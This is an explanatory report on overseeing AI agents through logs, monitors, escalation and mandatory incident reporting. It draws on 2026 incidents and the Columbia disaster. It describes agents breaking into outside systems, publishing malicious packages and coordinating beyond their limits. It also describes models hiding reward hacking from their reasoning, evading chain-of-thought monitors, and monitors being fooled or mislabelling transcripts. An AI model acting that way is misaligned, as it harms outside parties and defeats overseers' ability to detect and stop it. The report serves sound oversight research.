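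The same log that explains an accident can be used against an employee. The hotel's log might show that the manager took four seconds to approve the order and had reworded her instructions three times at half past ten at night. An investigator needs to know this, but her boss could bring it up at her next appraisal. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It doesn't require their consent or restrict the use of logs in appraisals, though other laws may. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on access and storage time. That would help, but the record would probably still include the manager's approval time, because it's evidence of whether she read the order.

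Another objection to detailed logs is the cost of storing them and having experts analyse them. Chan and colleagues suggest recording riskier activities in more detail and sometimes only summarising the rest, but people don't always know beforehand which actions will matter. A reasonable compromise is to keep a second record of payments, outgoing messages and deletions, where mistakes do more harm, and a single log of everything else.

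The objection about power is harder to answer. If banks and websites accepted only agents with identifiers from approved companies, people would have to use those companies' agents, even if the companies kept intrusive logs or served some languages badly. Relying on computing providers has a similar problem. A few providers dominate the market, so Chan and colleagues say monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

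They suggest starting with voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for adding identifiers. An independent body could certify the identifiers, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Governments could require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. Alternatively, governments could let people use agents without identifiers but consider the missing identifier when deciding who is liable for harm.

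Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards would do little to stop people who want to hide what their agents are doing. Requiring agents to have identifiers when they use a few dangerous services seems the best of these proposals, because it covers the cases where an unidentified agent could do the most damage and leaves people free to choose their own agents for everything else.

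## Can automated monitors find the few actions people need to see?

A complete and correct log is useful only if someone finds the entries that record harmful actions, and companies rely on monitors to find them. But harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms.

### How a monitor works

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to find out why a sales report loads slowly. To test the report on another machine, the agent copies the customer table to a public file-sharing site.

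A monitor could detect this from the agent's actions, because one of them is an upload command. But if the agent puts the upload into a script and runs that, the command may contain only the script's name. The monitor could also check the chain of thought for a statement that the agent needs to put a copy somewhere public, but the agent may never write its plan down. Network traffic would show two gigabytes going to an unfamiliar address, but not whether anyone had asked for the transfer.

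OpenAI says its monitors examine the available reasoning, single actions and sequences of actions together for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

The monitor then compares what it has read with a description of what the agent may do. Some monitors are general AI models that follow written instructions, such as "flag any transfer of customer data outside the company". Others are classifiers, programs that engineers train on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Many monitors produce a score, and the company sets the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold from 80 out of 100 to 60 will catch more harmful actions but also produce more false alarms.

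The company's settings determine what happens after a monitor flags something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, says a flagged response could be blocked, replaced with a safer one or reviewed in more depth. The monitor can also page somebody or file a report for staff to read in the morning. OpenAI reserves round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts.

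### Before, during or after the action

Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI feature, auto-review, check an agent's action before it runs. Like a person's approval, this can prevent immediate harm, but the check has to work without knowing the action's result, and every false alarm interrupts useful work. When auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason, keeps running and can try something else. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its evaluations. According to Anthropic, this classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

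A monitor that follows a run and sends alerts doesn't delay the agent. It can also assess several actions together, which matters if an agent opens a file at nine o'clock and uploads it at ten. But the agent keeps acting until somebody responds.

Offline monitors read the transcript after the run, or during it without delaying the agent. Because the agent doesn't wait for their answer, a company can use a slower and more capable model, and the transcript includes the result of every action. In the invented case, an offline monitor might detect that the agent never deleted the public copy of the customer table, but a stranger may have downloaded the copy by then.

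### What rare events do to an accurate monitor

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches nine harmful actions, misses one, and raises about 1,000 false flags. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 84 hours, or two weeks of full-time work.

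The share of flags that are true is:

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Here *h* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. In this example, only 0.9% of flags, or one in 112, mark a harmful action. The monitor correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless actions unflagged, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones.

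A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions instead of nine would still leave people with about 84 hours of review. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce that to nine hours. So once a monitor catches most of the harmful actions, its designers can usually help reviewers more by removing false alarms, provided they don't also remove true flags.

One way to do this is to have a second, more careful monitor check the flags before people see them. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 95% of the false ones, people have about 58 flags to read, which takes five hours, and eight of them are true. Another way is to rank the flags and have people read only the top 100. The last row of the table shows the result if seven of the nine true flags are among those 100.

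| Arrangement | Harmful actions among the flags people read | False alarms they read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| One monitor with a tenth of the false alarms | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| One monitor and a second stage | 8 | 50 | 5 |
| One monitor, with people reading the top 100 flags | 7 | 93 | 8 |

Anthropic's wide search of old transcripts also needed a second stage, because the first scan picked out 9.2 million of them. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person nearly 400 years of full-time work.

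A second stage can't recover anything the first one missed. It also helps less if both make the same mistakes. If an agent writes a convincing excuse and both monitors are AI models that read it, the second may remove the flags people most needed to see.

Ranking works best if it considers the possible damage as well as the probability that something is wrong. Suppose one flag has a 50% chance of being a real problem that would cost €100 to fix, and another has a 2% chance of being a leak that would cost €1 million. The expected loss is €50 for the first and €20,000 for the second, so a reviewer should check the possible leak first, even though it is almost certainly a false alarm.

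Ranking actions by apparent bad intent would probably work less well. *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company analysed a million coding-agent tasks to develop a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can still delete a customer's data, so the reviewer needs to know what the agent is about to do more than whether it means harm.

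### When people dismiss a true flag

The arithmetic so far leaves out the chance that reviewers read a true flag and dismiss it. People in Wolfe's image searches missed 30% of targets about as rare as the true flags here. If the company's reviewers did equally badly, they would dismiss about three of the nine true flags.

Reviewers at Anthropic made this kind of mistake when they dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. These environments are automatically scored tasks that models practise on, and a flawed one can reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided what to do about them, but by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

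True flags were probably too common for rarity to explain these dismissals. When Anthropic froze its environments for about a month in April to overhaul them, it flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems that ranged from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. Overwork seems a likelier cause, but Anthropic hasn't published the reviewers' reasons or said how many flags they wrongly dismissed. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

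Wrong dismissals can also make the monitor worse. If reviewers dismiss three of nine true flags, the company's records will show six true flags and 1,003 false alarms. Engineers who rely on those records may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms without realizing that they are losing real cases. To guard against this, a second person could recheck a sample of the dismissed flags without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

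### How monitors did on the 2026 incidents

OpenAI claims, based on a test on the old records, that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In preliminary experiments, it also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI hasn't published the number of runs or the rate of false alarms.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of three break-ins by its models. In the first, Mythos 5 published the malicious package. In the second, an internal research model attacked outside systems and stopped when it realised they were real. In the third, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's assessment and are shares of the model's actions or turns.

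| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, before each action | 66% denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged; incident probably missed | Incident flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack |
| Offline monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% flagged | Incident probably missed | Not published |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, actions only | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

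Even over more than a thousand actions, a denial rate of 7% may not be enough to alert the user, because auto mode asks the user only after three denials in a row. If denials came at random, this would happen after about 7 actions at a rate of 66%, and after about 3,100 actions at a rate of 7%. Real denials probably come in clusters, so 3,100 is likely too high, but the internal research model could clearly have gone on for a long time before anyone heard about it. Anthropic thinks auto mode denied so little because the attack resembled an ordinary exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block intended exercises of this kind.

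An agent's response to a denial also matters. When Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points where auto mode would have blocked it, the model often tried something similar and got blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The experiments were limited, and Anthropic didn't establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually have gotten past the blocks.

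The offline monitor's result on Mythos 5 is more worrying. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated the activity as permitted on that basis. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, or roughly 19, but Anthropic still considers the incident a probable miss. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags a harmless run gets. If the rate there is also about 1%, this run would not have stood out.

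When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The internal research model's incident suggests that monitors should still read what agents write about themselves. The actions and their results alone didn't make the harm clear, and the monitor caught the incident only after the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

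A company could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought, and review anything that either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents in these transcripts. It would also cost about twice as much, and could nearly double the number of false alarms if the two versions make different mistakes.

When one model checks another, the monitor may also have faults of its own. In simulations by Anthropic, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Axios quotes a warning that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects the model it is checking. The 2026 incidents show no sign of this. Anthropic's offline monitor failed because it accepted a bad argument, which is a more ordinary fault and probably easier to fix.

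### Why a test with hindsight flatters a monitor

The classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped all three of Anthropic's incidents. They raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), before the agents had done much, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have flagged a run that stayed inside its sandbox just as quickly. Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in its cybersecurity evaluations because they raise so many flags there.

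Replaying a known incident tests only whether a monitor catches the actions it should flag, so a monitor that flagged every action would get a perfect score. To find out whether a monitor is useful, a company also has to run it on many ordinary transcripts and count the false alarms.

The people who build a monitor may also already know what behaviour it needs to catch. OpenAI says that, when it reviewed the incident, it made its monitor better at catching the types of behaviour involved "using the hindsight of our investigation". It doesn't say whether the monitors in its more-than-a-day estimate include those improvements. If they do, the estimate shows that OpenAI could now catch a repeat of July, but it is weaker evidence that the monitors would have worked in July or will catch something different next year. The same doubt applies to the classifier that Anthropic built for its evaluations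 after its own incidents. Anthropic says this classifier reliably catches the behaviour in those incidents.

Auto mode is a fairer test, because Anthropic hadn't designed it for this kind of failure. It did well on two incidents and badly on the third, which is closer to what a company should expect when its agents do something new.

A replay also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. Those may well be the hardest for monitors to detect, so a monitor's success on known incidents probably overstates its success on all incidents. A better test would mix incidents that the monitor's designers have never seen into ordinary work, with both missed incidents and false alarms reported publicly. Neither company has published such a test for these monitors.

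### Why written reasoning is good evidence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote plainly about what they were doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why this can happen. In the later stage of training, developers reward a model for its final answer and usually don't score its reasoning directly. The model may learn to keep bad intentions out of its answers, where showing them loses reward, but still write about them in its chain of thought.

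On hard tasks, a model also has to write out some of its steps, as most people do when they multiply two six-digit numbers, because it can do only so much calculation before it produces the next word. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) calls this the necessity argument and notes that it shows the information must be in the chain of thought, but not that people can understand it. In practice they usually can, because models learn from ordinary language and tend to reason in it.

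An agent may need to write a long plan to break into a server, but it can delete a folder without writing anything first. A monitor that reads only chains of thought is therefore probably better at catching elaborate attacks than simple destructive actions.

Investigators also rely on written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outsiders who examined the July records, said that its absence "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

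### How training can hide the reasoning

If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model can learn to stop writing it without changing what it does. Google found this in a small training run that did not contribute to any of its released models. The run penalised reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut, but the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

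Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language that openly described taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

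Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by how often the model talked about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk.

In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. That makes the penalty a convincing explanation for the silence, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

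Anthropic found that it had made a similar mistake. Several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to score models' chains of thought. It hasn't published an estimate of the effect. But if two leading developers did this by accident, a company that relies on chain-of-thought monitors should regularly check that its training isn't scoring the reasoning.

This also limits how a company can use its monitor's findings. If it penalises a model for flagged behaviour during training, the model may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour. When Anthropic adapted its new classifier for training environments, it changed the design to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

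### Does the stated reason drive the action?

Even without such pressure, a model's written reasons may have little to do with what it does. Anthropic tested this on the Mythos 5 incident. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against a simulation should have stopped it. Researchers restarted the run from several points and edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but usually still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

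Anthropic also asked the model afterwards whether its actions might have caused harm. It was more likely to admit this when the researchers told it that no outsider would see the answer. Its answers were inconsistent, so this is weaker evidence than the edited transcripts. Both results suggest that a monitor should check a model's explanation against its actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research that also suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

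Newer models may be harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, which it released after the July incident, could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could, mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, which should leave monitors with fewer violations to catch but doesn't make them better at catching those that occur.

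*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that Astra can do more than Sol without writing anything down and has more control over what it does write. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

Developers may not notice such a change. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring that control didn't exist yet.

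Some of the alarm about Astra concerned its reported use of recurrent depth, which lets a model process the same piece of text several times before writing the next one. The model can then do more thinking that never appears in the transcript. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called this "potentially reckless" in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that Astra can't do vastly more hidden reasoning than earlier models, because extra passes eventually stop helping and OpenAI has probably limited them further.

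Outsiders can't settle this without more information from OpenAI. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many consecutive reasoning steps a model can take without writing any down. If companies published this figure for each model, people could at least tell whether it was rising. OpenAI's evasion tests seem a better reason for concern than the model's design, because the tests measured what the model could do.

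### What monitoring costs

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says it is devoting "significantly more compute" to this, but gives no figure. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its monitors use either.

The computation a monitor needs depends heavily on how much it rereads. If every action adds the same amount of text to a transcript, an offline monitor that reads a run of *n* actions once processes *n* actions' worth of text. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript before every action processes 1 + 2 + … + *n*, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2, actions' worth. For a run as long as Mythos 5's, with 1,881 actions, that is 941 times as much text as the offline monitor processes. Storing the results of earlier readings can greatly reduce the computation, but it still rises quickly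 with the length of the run.

A company could save money by having the monitor read only the last 20 actions each time, which would cost about 20 times as much as reading each action once. But Mythos 5 began publishing its package about 1,300 actions after it decided to, so this monitor would have seen the upload but not the plan.

Adding a full reading after every 100 actions would bring the total cost to about 30 times that of a single reading. In the Mythos 5 run, the first full reading would have come about 30 actions after the model settled on its plan and nearly 1,300 actions before it started the upload.

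## How does a warning reach someone who can stop the system?

After a monitor raises a flag, people still have to stop the agent. In a small team, one person may assess the flag and stop the agent within a minute. In a large company, this usually takes five steps, and a different team may handle each one.

| Step | Who acts | What they need to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A monitor or an employee | Whom to contact at that hour | The message sits in an inbox |
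| First assessment | On-call staff | What the agent had permission to do, and what earlier responders found | Staff find the cause and close the alert |
| Decision | Someone with authority over the run | How bad it could get, how sure anyone is, and how much time is left | The doubts drop out on the way up |
| Stop | Staff who operate the controls | Which agents to stop, including any that those agents created | Some agents keep running |
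| Restart | Someone who can refuse | Why it happened, and whether the repair deals with the cause | A working server passes for a solved problem |

At OpenAI, the warning of 27 June 2026 got as far as the on-call staff, who advised that the run could continue. A warning can also reach senior managers and still have no effect, as happened at NASA in January 2003.

### The pictures of Columbia's wing

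The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) follows the engineers' concern about the foam through the 16 days of the flight.

The alert worked well. Photo analysts spotted the strike the morning after launch and emailed a video clip to hundreds of people. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so that same day they asked a manager for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could take.

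The first assessment was less reliable. Engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with Crater, a program its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. This piece was about 400 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the program usually overestimated damage, but they agreed that they needed pictures.

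On 21 January Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team, asked for pictures through his engineering division instead of the mission's chain of command. Partly for this reason, managers treated the pictures as something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. Meanwhile, two other managers had contacted the military on their own initiative. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about this on 22 January and asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, but she didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

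A contractor's manager told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked them what that meant, most shrugged. In effect, they had to prove that the wing might be badly damaged before they could get the pictures that would show whether it was. Rocha wrote an email in which he called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printout to a colleague but never sent the email. He later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

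On 24 January so many engineers came to the team's briefing that people lined the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain its analysis was, but concluded that it didn't show a danger to the flight. An hour later the manager who had received the briefing summarised it aloud for Ham's team, without the charts, and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether any damage would just mean repairs after landing, and the manager said it would. The official minutes didn't mention the foam strike. According to Spaceflight Now, transcripts show that the attempts to get pictures never came up at meetings of Ham's team.

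The engineers also ended up calling the flight safe, and Rocha himself wrote on 26 January that he saw no safety issue for the landing, so this was not simply a case of managers ignoring engineers who knew the danger. The engineers were right that nobody could be confident without pictures. A full room discussed that doubt at seven in the morning, but the eight o'clock meeting heard only one sentence about it.

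Ham also believed that nobody could do anything about a damaged wing. The Board disagreed and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Its chairman, Hal Gehman, had earlier told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, as the journalist Tim Furniss reported.

### A warning that asks for a decision

A manager who hears "there's a lot of uncertainty, but we don't see a problem" has nothing to decide. A useful warning ends with a question that she can answer. Take the retailer whose agent was deleting real customers' records overnight. At 02:30 the night technician, who had no authority to stop it, could have sent this to the director of operations:

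> The agent tidying our customer database has been deleting real customers' records since 01:00. It only had permission to delete duplicates. Today's deliveries use the same records, so some parcels may have no address. I don't know yet how many are gone, or why it's treating them as duplicates. We can restore the records from last night's backup until 07:00, when the new backup overwrites it. Can I stop the agent now and cancel the 07:00 backup?

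The director can answer this warning from bed without opening a log. She learns what happened, which limit the agent crossed, what else may be affected and how long she has. The technician also says what he doesn't know. He could have spent another hour counting the missing customers, but the number wouldn't have changed her answer.

Now suppose the director relies on a dashboard. At 02:30 it shows 3,200 duplicates removed, 99.9% of actions completed without error and one open alert. Every figure could match what the software recorded, but the 3,200 "duplicates" include the deleted customers, so the night looks unusually productive and the alert looks like the least important item on the screen.

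Totals are useful for noticing trends over weeks. But they combine events with very different consequences, and an executive can't tell from a total that one of them needs a response by a deadline.

### OpenAI's rules after July

In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and it described new rules. Its chain-of-thought monitors now automatically notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

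OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. A new protocol will set out which teams must join a response, and who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The company hasn't published the names or job titles of the people who hold these powers.

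Stopping a system requires tools as well as permission. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and someone who wants to stop only those using the message board first has to find them. The company is building a way to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. It's also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, so in August the pause still depended on a person responding.

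If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the responders would have had to pause within an hour of the alert, even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes to go out. That deadline was 100 minutes before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets. The pause would have come in time if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and pausing had taken less than 100 minutes.

The alert of 27 June is a harder test, because the responders knew about the message board and judged it acceptable. If "false alarm" includes real behaviour that staff consider acceptable, the new rule would still have let them clear the alert within 30 minutes and continue the run. The list of behaviours may matter more here than the time limit, because it would require on-call staff to escalate coordination between isolated agents whether or not they found it worrying.

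There's very little evidence on how the rules have worked in practice. OpenAI's main evidence is its test of current monitors on the old records, which can't show whether people would have paused the runs. Singh notes that the agreed scope of METR's outside investigation excluded OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many severe pages its staff have received, how many of those they cleared within 30 minutes, or how many runs they paused by mistake.

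### Why make the pause the default?

A default pause shifts the burden of proof. NASA's engineers had to show that they needed pictures, and the mission would go on as planned until they did. Under OpenAI's rule, the run stops unless the responders can show that the alert is harmless. A shuttle in orbit can't be paused, but NASA could have taken pictures by default after any strike outside its experience. Under that default, an estimate from a program that nobody had tested on such large debris would hardly have been enough reason to cancel the pictures.

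The default also makes stopping easier for junior staff. Rocha thought he would have to go over his managers' heads, but someone who pauses a run because the half hour is up is only following the rule, and anyone who wants to continue has to make the case. With such a rule, the retailer's technician could have stopped the agent at 02:30 and asked the director whether to restart it.

Mistaken pauses cost money, because expensive computers stand idle, staff lose time and deadlines slip. A simple way to weigh this is to pause when

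*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause costs €50,000 and would prevent €5 million of harm. Then it's worth pausing whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. Responders who are 95% sure that it's a false alarm should still stop the run.

But by the same arithmetic, pausing for every flag can cost more than it saves. In the invented example of a monitor watching a million actions, one flag in 112 marked a harmful action. At €50,000 a pause, the company would spend €5.6 million to prevent each €5 million loss. After a second monitor checked the flags, about one in seven of the remaining flags was real, and preventing the same loss would cost about €360,000. So a default pause is worthwhile only if the alerts that trigger it are fairly accurate, which is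 a good reason for OpenAI to limit it to the most severe alerts.

A company may also get *H* wrong because someone else would bear the harm. In July, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have lost money and time by pausing. A responder who considers only their employer's losses will let runs continue too long.

Nobody has published the cost of mistakenly pausing a single evaluation. The nearest public example is a much larger pause that wasn't a mistake. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The reasons were the breach and a finding that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity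 risk. OpenAI says the work came at "significant cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure.

OpenAI has given a figure for the extra computing that earlier alerts require. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a new kind of monitoring, which checks a model's internal signals as it writes, adds roughly 20%. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues even in months when nothing goes wrong.

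### Who may restart?

After a stop, everybody can see what is being lost by pausing, and the danger may seem to have passed, as it did at OpenAI after the July server repair. The safety team Singh proposes would need its power to refuse at that point. A restart can also happen in stages. After its two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller ones first to see how the models behaved, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

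NASA already had a rule against restarting too soon. If managers classed a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to solve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank. Managers had classed every earlier loss they knew of from that spot as an anomaly. This time they only asked for a report on the cause, due after the next launch, and then let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight.

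Ham had attended the review that approved further shuttle flights. During *Columbia*'s flight, she looked at the review's reasoning again and wrote to her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". She was mainly worried about whether the same reasoning could support the next launch. The Board thought that pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time had probably influenced such decisions.

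NASA's managers got around the rule by choosing a milder label, and OpenAI's default pause could fail in the same way. The pause applies only to alerts rated most severe, so a company in a hurry could keep the rule but give fewer alerts that rating. An outsider could check for this by looking at the alerts rated just below that level.

### Naming someone responsible

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for the habit of leaving a shared duty to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents.

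In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and the budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

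The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Anthropic models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

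In a second experiment the agents built a news recommender, which had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The table gives the average percentage-point improvement over a plain team in the share of sepsis cases caught and in the share of recommended news articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
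| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In the sepsis experiment, a lead alone brought the team level with a single agent. In the news experiment, a lead alone made no clear difference, and only the lead and document together nearly closed the gap between the team and a single agent.

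Three more obvious remedies didn't reliably work: having agents review each other's code, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager. The last result should concern any company that relies mainly on telling staff to escalate. A reporting rule helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and in the plain sepsis teams an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of runs.

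Srinivasan and colleagues also checked whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on sepsis, but only 16% on news. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a convincing explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the news gap. Neither figure is proof that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours.

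The study included only Anthropic's models, so it's uncertain how far its findings apply to other agents, let alone to people. Human teams also tend to keep to their own part of the job. But the agents were copies of one model and had no careers to protect, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to Rocha's unsent email. NASA's engineers also saw the problem within a day, whereas most of the agent teams never saw theirs.

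The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and had the power to change it, and that combination is the part most likely to carry over. A title alone is much less effective. For example, NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request for pictures on 22 January and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

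## What must companies tell outsiders, and who checks what they say?

Even when a warning reaches the right manager, people outside the company may never hear of it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, and the Philadelphia police, found out only because Anthropic told them. Developers have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can bring lawsuits and bad headlines, reveal trade secrets and show attackers where a company is weak. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose details face more scrutiny than those that don't.

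California, New York and the EU have all adopted laws that make some reporting compulsory.

| Rule | Applies from | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
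| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026, but see below | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authorities |
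| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary; the duty behind it dates from 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The second is death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.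 The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

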